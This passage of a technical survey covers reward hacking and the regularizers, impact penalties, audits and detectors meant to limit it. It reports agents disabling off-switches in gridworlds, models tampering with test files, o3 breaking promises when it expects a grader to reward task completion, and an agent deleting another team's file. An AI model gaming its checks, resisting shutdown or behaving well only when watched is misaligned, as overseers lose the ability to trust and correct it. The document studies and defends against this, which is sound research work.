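A policy is a point in the same space, given by its occupancy measure (how often it takes each action in each state). For a single prompt, this is the list of response probabilities. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces and a deterministic policy at each corner. Training starts inside the solid and moves along the proxy's arrow. As long as the angle between this arrow and the true reward's arrow is below 90°, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face, it can only continue along that face, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

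This already happens with three responses. Let their proxy rewards be 1, 0.9 and 0, and consider two possible true rewards. Reward A gives the responses 0.6, 1 and 0, and reward B gives them 1, 0.6 and 0. A is at an angle of 29° to the proxy and B at 18°. Starting from an even split, the policy that raises the proxy reward fastest goes through these stages:

| | Response probabilities | Proxy reward | True reward if A | True reward if B |
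|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.633 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Reaches the boundary | 0.526, 0.474, 0 | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.811 |
| End | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Training first takes probability away from the third response, which scores lowest under every reward. Once the third response has no probability left, training can only move probability from the second response to the first, which scores higher under the proxy but lower under A.

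#### The stopping rule

Suppose that the policy's direction of travel is at an angle ψ to the proxy's arrow. The true reward's arrow may then be at an angle of up to ψ + θ to that direction, and if this exceeds 90°, the true reward may be falling. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}}\;<\;\sin\theta\;\|\hat r\|_2 ,$$

where distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between occupancy measures. For θ = 30°, training stops when the gain per unit of distance falls below half its initial value. In the example it drops from 0.78 to 0.07 at the boundary, so training stops there.

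Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule picks the policy with the best worst case among those on the training path, if the gain per unit of distance keeps falling. The uncertainty set contains all true rewards within θ of the proxy, scaled to the same size. If we rescale the true reward to fit the proxy as closely as possible, the right-hand side of the rule is also the length of the largest reward error the assumption allows. The assumption thus limits the total error but not where it falls, like the Frobenius limit in regression.

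They also derive the penalty that gives the best worst case among all policies, including those that training would never pass through. It changes the objective to

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r]-\tan\theta\;\|\hat r\|_2\,\|\eta_{\perp}\|_2 ,$$

where η⊥ is the part of the occupancy measure at right angles to the proxy's arrow, leaving out anything that is the same for all policies. The penalty discourages differences in behavior that the proxy doesn't reward, because a hidden part of the true reward might count against them. In the example it selects the same policy as the stopping rule.

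#### The price

Stopping early loses reward whenever the proxy was right. If the true reward is B, stopping at the boundary gives 0.811, while continuing would have given 1. Such losses are typical because, at the point where the rule stops, further training would usually lower only one of the possible true rewards and raise most of the others.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how much reward the stopping rule loses in small simulated environments with random rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was closer to the true reward. They recommend the rule only where avoiding a fall is essential.

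The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle. If the limit is too low, the policy may hack the reward as badly as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments or from the amount of data behind a learned reward. But a sample of ordinary behavior can miss a rare hack, just as it can when designers estimate a proxy's correlation with the true reward.

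### Side effects

A side effect is a change that the task doesn't require and the reward doesn't cover. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the reward that designers want into one part for the task and another for how the agent should treat everything else. The second part is much harder to write down, because it would have to list everything that could go wrong. Designers can replace it with an impact penalty, which penalizes changes in general. This makes sense if the environment already suits the people in it, so that most large changes would make it worse.

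#### Two ways to measure impact

Both of the best-known penalties compare the agent's situation with a *baseline*, such as the situation if it had done nothing. *Relative reachability*, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, counts lost options. Let *R*(*s*, *z*) measure how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *z*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with the number of steps and is zero if *z* is out of reach. With *n* states in total, the penalty for being in state *s* when the baseline is *s*′ is

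$$\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_z \max\big(R(s',z)-R(s,z),\,0\big).$$

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But once the agent has broken one vase, it can't get back, and breaking a hundred more wouldn't increase the penalty.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent *n* auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward of kind *i* that the agent could still collect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty is the average change in these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

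$$\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big| .$$

The penalty is also rescaled so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The agent never receives the auxiliary rewards. It only has to stay about as able to earn them as it was before.

#### The errors that these penalties cover

Turner and colleagues don't derive AUP from a worst case. They even reject robust optimization for this problem, because designers may be unable to specify a reasonable set of possible rewards. The dual-norm identity from regression nevertheless provides such a set. If *v*ᵢ is the change in auxiliary value *i*, then

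$$\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i |v_i|\;=\;\max_{|c_i|\le\beta/n\ \text{for every}\ i}\;\sum_i c_i v_i .$$

By this derivation, AUP protects against a proxy that omits one term for each auxiliary goal, each with an unknown weight *c*ᵢ between −β/*n* and β/*n*. Relative reachability has the same form, but its weights lie between zero and β/*n*, because max(*x*, 0) is the largest value of *cx* for *c* between zero and one.

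Suppose an action lowers one auxiliary value by 0.3 and raises another by 0.1. With β = 1 and two goals, the AUP penalty is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. If only decreases count, the penalty is 0.15. This version assumes that designers may have forgotten to value something the agent destroys, but not that they may have forgotten to forbid something the agent gains, such as the ability to avoid being switched off.

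The equality holds for one action at a time, so the adversary may choose new weights at every step. A real omission would have fixed weights, so the effects of opening a door and closing it again would roughly cancel out, but AUP penalizes both actions. Over a whole episode, the penalty is therefore only an upper bound on the damage from such an omission.

As in regression, replacing the worst case with an average gives a different penalty. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) assume that people have a fixed chance *p* of revealing the true reward at each step. The best policy until then maximizes the expected reward minus *p*/(1 − *p*) times the average fall in attainable value. This average has no absolute values, so gains offset losses. In the example above, the average fall is only 0.1. An agent that gains more abilities than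 it loses receives a bonus. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that such an agent may prevent people from correcting it, since correction would interfere with its present objective.

#### A test on five small boards

*Gridworlds* are small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one from Leike, Martic and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a box is in the agent's way. The shortest path to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and a slightly longer path leaves it movable. The reward counts only the steps and the goal, while a hidden performance score also subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in the corner.

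Turner and colleagues used a version of this board and four others. On the second, the shortest path runs into a person. On the third, the agent can disable its off-switch. On the fourth, it earns its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and must not put the vase back afterward. On the last, it should let a pallet reach the person waiting for it. With 30 random auxiliary goals and β = 0.67, the results were:

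| | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with skipping one action | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

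The agents in the last four rows planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board. A version of AUP that learned without a model failed the off-switch test, because it compared only the immediate effects of each action and the shutdown came later.

The version that penalizes only decreases in the auxiliary values failed this test for the reason we would expect from its uncertainty set. Escaping shutdown raises those values, and this version doesn't penalize increases.

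#### The choice of baseline

The other failures come from the baseline. The agent stopped a moving pallet because the penalty counted any difference from the starting state as a change. When the baseline was instead what would have happened if the agent had never acted, saving a vase counted as a change, because the vase would otherwise have broken. The agent collected its reward for saving the vase and then put it back on the belt to avoid further penalties. Comparing each action only with skipping that action solves both problems, since the agent is penalized once for saving the vase and can't undo that penalty by putting it back.

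The penalty treats the terms omitted from the reward as zero at the baseline, so it assumes that the baseline is acceptable. That assumption fails for an agent driving a car if the baseline is doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that doing nothing on a winding road leads to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the penalty would not penalize the agent for spilling it. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but it is hard to define one that works for every task.

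Comparing each action with skipping it also removes the agent's incentive to undo harm. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops, which will let the wind knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door and saves the vase. They conclude that no existing baseline allows useful repairs while preventing harmful ones.

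#### The choice of auxiliary goals

The derivation covers only omissions that can be expressed as a weighted combination of the auxiliary values. Five random goals were enough for this on the board with the box. Turner and colleagues explain that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. An action that makes many situations unreachable lowers the value of most goals, including random ones.

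In Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single auxiliary goal reduced side effects in SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The goal was to maximize the output of a small network that had learned to compress the screen into one number. Side effects meant damage to green patterns, which the reward ignored. In the task with the most random change, the agent earned 111% of the reward of ordinary training and caused 39% of the side effects. In a task that involved removing red cells, the penalty prevented only a quarter of the side effects. The results with four or eight goals surprised Turner, who had found on the small boards that more goals meant fewer side effects.

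The penalty weight, β, also matters. On the small boards, an agent with β above 1 never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance to earn the auxiliary rewards. In SafeLife, agents with a large β stopped moving. Turner and colleagues advise starting with a large weight and reducing it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a later method that adjusts the weight while the agent operates and guarantees a limit on how often violations occur. It also replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary scores.

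An impact penalty might have deterred the agent that deleted another team's file to free up space, if one of the penalty's auxiliary goals depended on the file. Such penalties are less suited to errors in how the proxy rates the task itself. A chatbot's flattering but false answer may affect every auxiliary value exactly as an honest answer would, in which case both answers receive the same penalty.

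## Can any regularizer tell a reward hack from a correct answer?

No regularizer can reliably tell a reward hack from a correct answer using only what a verifier reports during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by showing that swapping correct answers and hacks leaves training unchanged. A penalty can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers only if engineers add an assumption or information about which accepted answers are wrong. In one of the paper's experiments, about 70 checked answers were enough.

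### Two programs that pass the same tests

Moya and colleagues consider a verifier that gives a reward of 1 to every response it accepts and 0 to the rest. It accepts all correct responses and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. The average reward is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of a hack, so it doesn't depend on how accepted responses divide between the two.

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts a list, and the tests contain no repeated numbers. Program A keeps repeated numbers and program B drops them, so both pass. At first the model writes A 30% of the time, B 3% of the time, and otherwise a third program that fails.

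In the simplest model that Moya and colleagues analyze, the policy has a separate adjustable score for each program, and training follows the exact gradient of the reward without a penalty. Each update then raises the score of an accepted program in proportion to how often the policy already writes it. Starting from these rates, training goes through the following stages:

| | Program A | Program B | Accepted |
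|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 3.0% | 33% |
| B at its peak | 53% | 3.4% | 56% |
| Later | 97% | 1.1% | 98% |

Training has worked well if the task was to sort the list and keep every item, but if the task was to list the distinct values, B is the correct program and training has replaced it with a hack. Under a KL penalty, the best policy would keep the original ratio of ten to one, but gradient ascent on the reward alone favors the more common accepted program.

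In a neural network, the programs also share parameters. Let *q* be the share of accepted responses that are hacks, and let *s* be the gradient of the log probability of a group of responses: correct ones (G), hacks (H) or rejected ones (N). Moya and colleagues show that *q* grows exactly when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2>0 .$$

The second term is never negative and grows as hacks become more common, so hacking can reinforce itself. The first term is positive if changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct ones. It can also be negative and reverse the growth. Correct responses become rarer only when the shift toward hacks outweighs the gain from more responses being accepted. In a small simulation that started with two thirds of responses accepted, correctness rose throughout when 10% of the accepted responses were hacks, rose and then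 fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%.

### Exchanging the correct answers and the hacks

Now compare two training runs that differ only in which program is correct:

1. Both runs start with the same model, and we use the same random numbers in both, so they draw the same prompt and the same response.
2. The verifier accepts A and B in both runs, so it returns the same reward.
3. Any penalty computed from the policy, a reference policy and the rewards is also the same, and so is the update.
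4. The two models therefore remain identical, and so do their records. By repeating the argument, we can extend this to every later step.

The record here can include every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient, as well as the model's parameters. Better logging therefore doesn't help.

Moya and colleagues ask whether a training rule can achieve *selective control*, which means making hacks rarer at every moment without making correct responses rarer. If A is correct, the rule must make B rarer but not A, and if B is correct, it must do the reverse. No rule can do both, because the probabilities of A and B change in the same way in both runs. A rule can make hacks rarer in both runs only by making correct answers rarer too. Random choices by the rule don't help, because they contain no information about which program is correct.

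No method can detect from the record whether hacks even exist. If the task allows either program, neither is a hack, but the record is the same, so an alarm based on it would go off just as often without hacks as with them. If we know that one of the two programs is a hack, any method of guessing which one has at least a 50% chance of being wrong in one of the two runs.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible assignment of correctness to the accepted responses, but not success on particular tasks. A person who reads the prompt will usually know whether to keep repeated numbers, and a capable language model acting as judge may also get this right. Such a judge relies on knowledge that connects a program's text to its correctness. This knowledge can exclude one of the two runs, and so can an assumption about the task's structure.

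Everitt and colleagues' theorem, in which every true reward could be the opposite of what it seems, uses the same logic. Moya and colleagues' version applies even to a verifier that is right about everything it rejects. Allowing the verifier to reject some correct responses wouldn't help, because that only adds possibilities.

### Three penalties that cannot tell the difference

Moya and colleagues apply the theorem to three regularizers. For the KL penalty, they use Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far the probability of hacks can move:

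$$\big|\,p_{\text{hack}}(\pi)-p_{\text{hack}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})} .$$

A KL divergence of 0.02 from the reference policy limits the change in hack rate to ten percentage points, so if the reference hacks 3% of the time, the trained policy can hack at most 13% of the time. The same bound applies to the rate of correct responses, and it limits the size of the change but not its direction. A policy that has replaced correct responses with hacks can satisfy it as easily as one that has done the opposite. The bound therefore keeps the hack rate low only if the reference policy rarely hacks.

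Keeping the divergence this small also takes a very strong penalty. Exact gradient ascent never lowers the penalized score, so if training starts at the reference policy, the divergence can't exceed the possible gain in reward divided by β. In the sorting example that is 0.67/β, so a limit of 0.02 requires β of about 34. Passing the tests would then multiply a program's relative probability by 1.03, and the model would learn almost nothing. With a weak penalty, the best policy writes A 91% of the time and B 9% of the time, at a divergence of 1.1. For the same KL penalty, hacks become more common by 6 points if B is the hack and by 61 points if A is.

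The gradient penalty fails most clearly with a verifier that accepts every answer. Every policy then has an average reward of 1, so the gradient and the penalty are zero everywhere, however often the model is wrong.

In a less extreme test, Moya and colleagues simulated a policy that chose among 48 responses to each of eight prompts. Two groups of responses passed the verifier and a third did not, and each group initially had a third of the probability. The researchers measured how often training with a gradient penalty made hacks rarer without making correct responses rarer, first with one accepted group as the correct one and then with the other:

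| Penalty weight | First group correct | Second group correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Always |
| 1 | Never | Over half the time |
| 4 | Never | Never |
| 16 | Under a quarter of the time | Never |

Changing the weight changed which assumption training happened to suit. At no point did an update achieve selective control under both.

Their last example penalizes changes in the relative probability of two accepted responses. The penalty is proportional to *e*², where *e* is the log ratio of the two probabilities minus the same log ratio under the reference policy. In the sorting example, it would keep the ratio of A to B near ten to one. This prevents a loss if B is correct, but also an improvement if A is correct.

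The penalty can even undo an earlier improvement. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, one correct and one wrong, and the verifier accepts both. The reference policy gives each half the time, and the current policy gives the correct one 88% of the time, so *e* is 2. The reward is always 1, so only the penalty affects training. The penalty reduces *e* as intended, but this makes the policy less accurate. When *e* has halved, the policy is correct 73% of the time, and as *e* approaches zero, this falls toward 50%.

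### Where a regularizer's guarantee comes from

This is consistent with the exact guarantees derived earlier, because each depends on a condition that the training record can't confirm. For the KL penalty, the reward error must lie within the exponential budget, either as it stands or after subtracting a constant. That constant depends on how often the reference policy hacks, and therefore on which accepted responses are hacks.

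For the sorting example with β = 0.5, the numbers are:

| | If A is correct | If B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized score of the best policy | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Constant subtracted for the error | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Guaranteed share of correct programs | 48% | 3% |
| Actual share of correct programs | 71% | 7% |

The policy, its reward and its penalty are the same in both columns, but the guarantee is useful in only one, because hacks are rare under the reference policy only in that column. An engineer who relies on the 48% is assuming that hacks are rare in this way, since the penalty only converts that assumption into a number.

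The theorem supporting the gradient penalty also assumes that similar actions have similar true rewards. The sorting programs break this assumption because their code is similar, but in Python `sorted(x)` keeps repeated numbers and `sorted(set(x))` drops them. In experiments, the penalty worked on the tasks tested, which is consistent with the theorem.

### Checking some of the accepted answers

An *audit* reveals whether an accepted response is correct. In the sorting example, one audit of either program rules out one of the two possibilities. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each training update. Let *g* be the gradient of the average reward and *h* the gradient of the probability of hacks, which they estimate from the audited responses. The simplest correction subtracts λ*h* from *g*, which is the same as changing the reward for a hack from 1 to 1 − λ. If λ = 1 and every accepted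 response is audited, this is the same as training on correctness.

Since responses share parameters, suppressing hacks can also suppress correct responses. The researchers therefore remove the part of *h* that would slow the growth in acceptance, and use the update

$$g-\lambda h_{\perp},\qquad h_{\perp}=h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g .$$

This *projected* correction has no effect on the rate at which acceptance grows at that moment. Whatever probability it takes from hacks must therefore go to correct responses. Hacks become rarer, and correct responses more common, whenever

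$$\lambda\,\|h_{\perp}\|^2>g\cdot h ,$$

so the correction has to be stronger than the pull toward hacks from the reward. If it stays strong enough throughout training, the hacks' share of accepted responses has an upper bound, which falls as λ grows.

The theorem assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response, and that accurate audits cover every hack the policy gives. Engineers can also audit a random sample. If they audit a quarter of the accepted responses, they count each hack they find four times. The correction is then right on average, but noisier. The correction is zero if *h* points in the same direction as *g*, because no update can make hacks rarer without also slowing acceptance.

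Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. It had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt also contained a hint in which the last pair was right and the rest was wrong, so copying the hint was a hack. Earlier training had shown the model correct solutions, copied hints and failures. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then used just 320 responses per run. The results on test prompts, averaged over five runs, were:

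| | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| No audits | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| All accepted responses audited, projected | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| All accepted responses audited, not projected | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| A quarter audited, projected | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| A quarter audited, not projected | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, so an engineer who looked only at the reward would have noticed no problem. The results with full auditing are less remarkable than they look, because the engineer could have trained directly on correctness. Rejected responses are always wrong here, so full auditing reveals whether each training response is correct. The result with a quarter audited is more useful, since it took an average of only 72 audits per run.

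Projection helped early in training. With full auditing, the projected correction reached 85.0% correct on a separate set of prompts after five of the 20 rounds, against 65.6% without projection, but this advantage was gone by the end. None of the runs used a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how audits and regularizers work together. The task also has one obvious hack, and a program can check every answer exactly, whereas audits of real work would be slower and sometimes wrong.

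### Penalizing hacks that a detector can find

Auditing is unnecessary where engineers know what a hack looks like. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which a model has to combine given numbers into a target number by arithmetic. The model can edit both its solution file and the test file, so it can cheat by making the test accept anything or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

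Models were first trained on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. Every solution that passed the test was kept, including the roughly 1.2% that cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was trained on these solutions first, it cheated in 96% of its responses after reinforcement learning.

One remedy is to penalize detected hacks. A correct solution earns 1, a hack earns 1 − *p* and a failure earns 0, with *p* between 0.25 and 0.75. The simplest audit correction changes the reward in the same way. Khalifa and colleagues point out that the penalty doesn't require knowing the correct answer in this environment, because every hack involves tampering with one of the files and can be detected by comparing the files before and after. The theorem doesn't apply under this kind of structural assumption, which specifies which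 of two accepted responses is the hack.

The penalties brought the hacking rate below 20%, and the share of genuinely solved problems kept rising. A strict instruction not to tamper also suppressed hacking, but the share of solved problems fell to zero. Removing the cheating examples before any training worked best. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems.

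The penalties also reduced cheating on ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the model up to three tests for each problem and used another language model to identify cheating. That model's judgments agreed moderately to substantially with people's. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell as the penalty increased. On HumanEval, it was 0.38 without a penalty and 0.15 with the largest one. On a harder collection, LeetCodeDataset, the corresponding shares were 0.14 and 0.03. The HumanEval share was still well above the model's share before this training, which was 0.03.

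The cheating on these problems also took a different form, such as returning the expected answers to the visible tests. Comparing files can't detect this, because the cheat is in the file the model is supposed to edit. So the penalty reduced a kind of hack that its detector would have missed, but it may not always do so. The hacks in training were also blatant and took a single step, whereas an agent might spread a hack over a long task.

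### Testing the verifier before training

Engineers can also use information about correctness to identify a verifier's errors before training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) studies models that explain why a security policy allows or blocks a request. A program can compute exactly which features of the request matter, so every explanation has a known true score. Before training, the researchers measured how often each of several imperfect verifiers preferred the worse of two explanations.

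One verifier checked only whether the features named in an explanation were enough to settle the decision. It scored the worse explanation higher 21% of the time because it didn't penalize irrelevant features. Training on it produced that same error, with explanations naming more and more features. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score raised the true score to 0.87. Verifiers whose errors mostly preserved the ranking of explanations did little harm. The measurements predicted the type of failure, but their relation to the size of the damage did not replicate with other models and settings.

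Such a test gives engineers choosing a regularizer evidence about the direction of the verifier's errors, which the training record can't provide. To run it, they need a sample of responses whose true scores they know.

### When a model learns what the grader wants

Audits and detectors help by finding wrong responses in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a problem that can remain when every response in training is right. A model may behave well because it expects a grader to reward good behavior, and behave differently when it expects something else. They call this *reward-seeking*.

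To measure it, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described company leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents never described how a model behaves, so any difference between the copies should come from what they learned about the grader and the leaders.

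In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the results for two versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version breaks its promise | 40% | 24% |
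| Late version breaks its promise | 87% | 9% |

After more reinforcement learning, honesty depended much more on what the model believed about the grader. Training that rewards hacks also made behavior depend more on such beliefs. In a test of coding style, the grader's supposed preference shifted gpt-oss-120b's choices by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for a version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

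These results cast doubt on the assumption that a model's scored responses in training are a good guide to its responses elsewhere. Moya and colleagues keep the prompts fixed, so in their theory a response that becomes rarer in training also becomes rarer outside it. Every uncertainty set in the earlier sections consists of errors in the rewards of particular responses. But if a model keeps its promise because it expects a check, the reward for that response is not an error. An audit would mark the response as correct, and training would reinforce it.

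A model that pursues its developers' goals and a model that pursues a high score can give identical responses throughout training, so even a complete set of audits may not distinguish them. Unlike the two runs in the exchange argument, these models would have different parameters, so inspecting their internal activity might help. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor of this kind that detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was tracking its grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.
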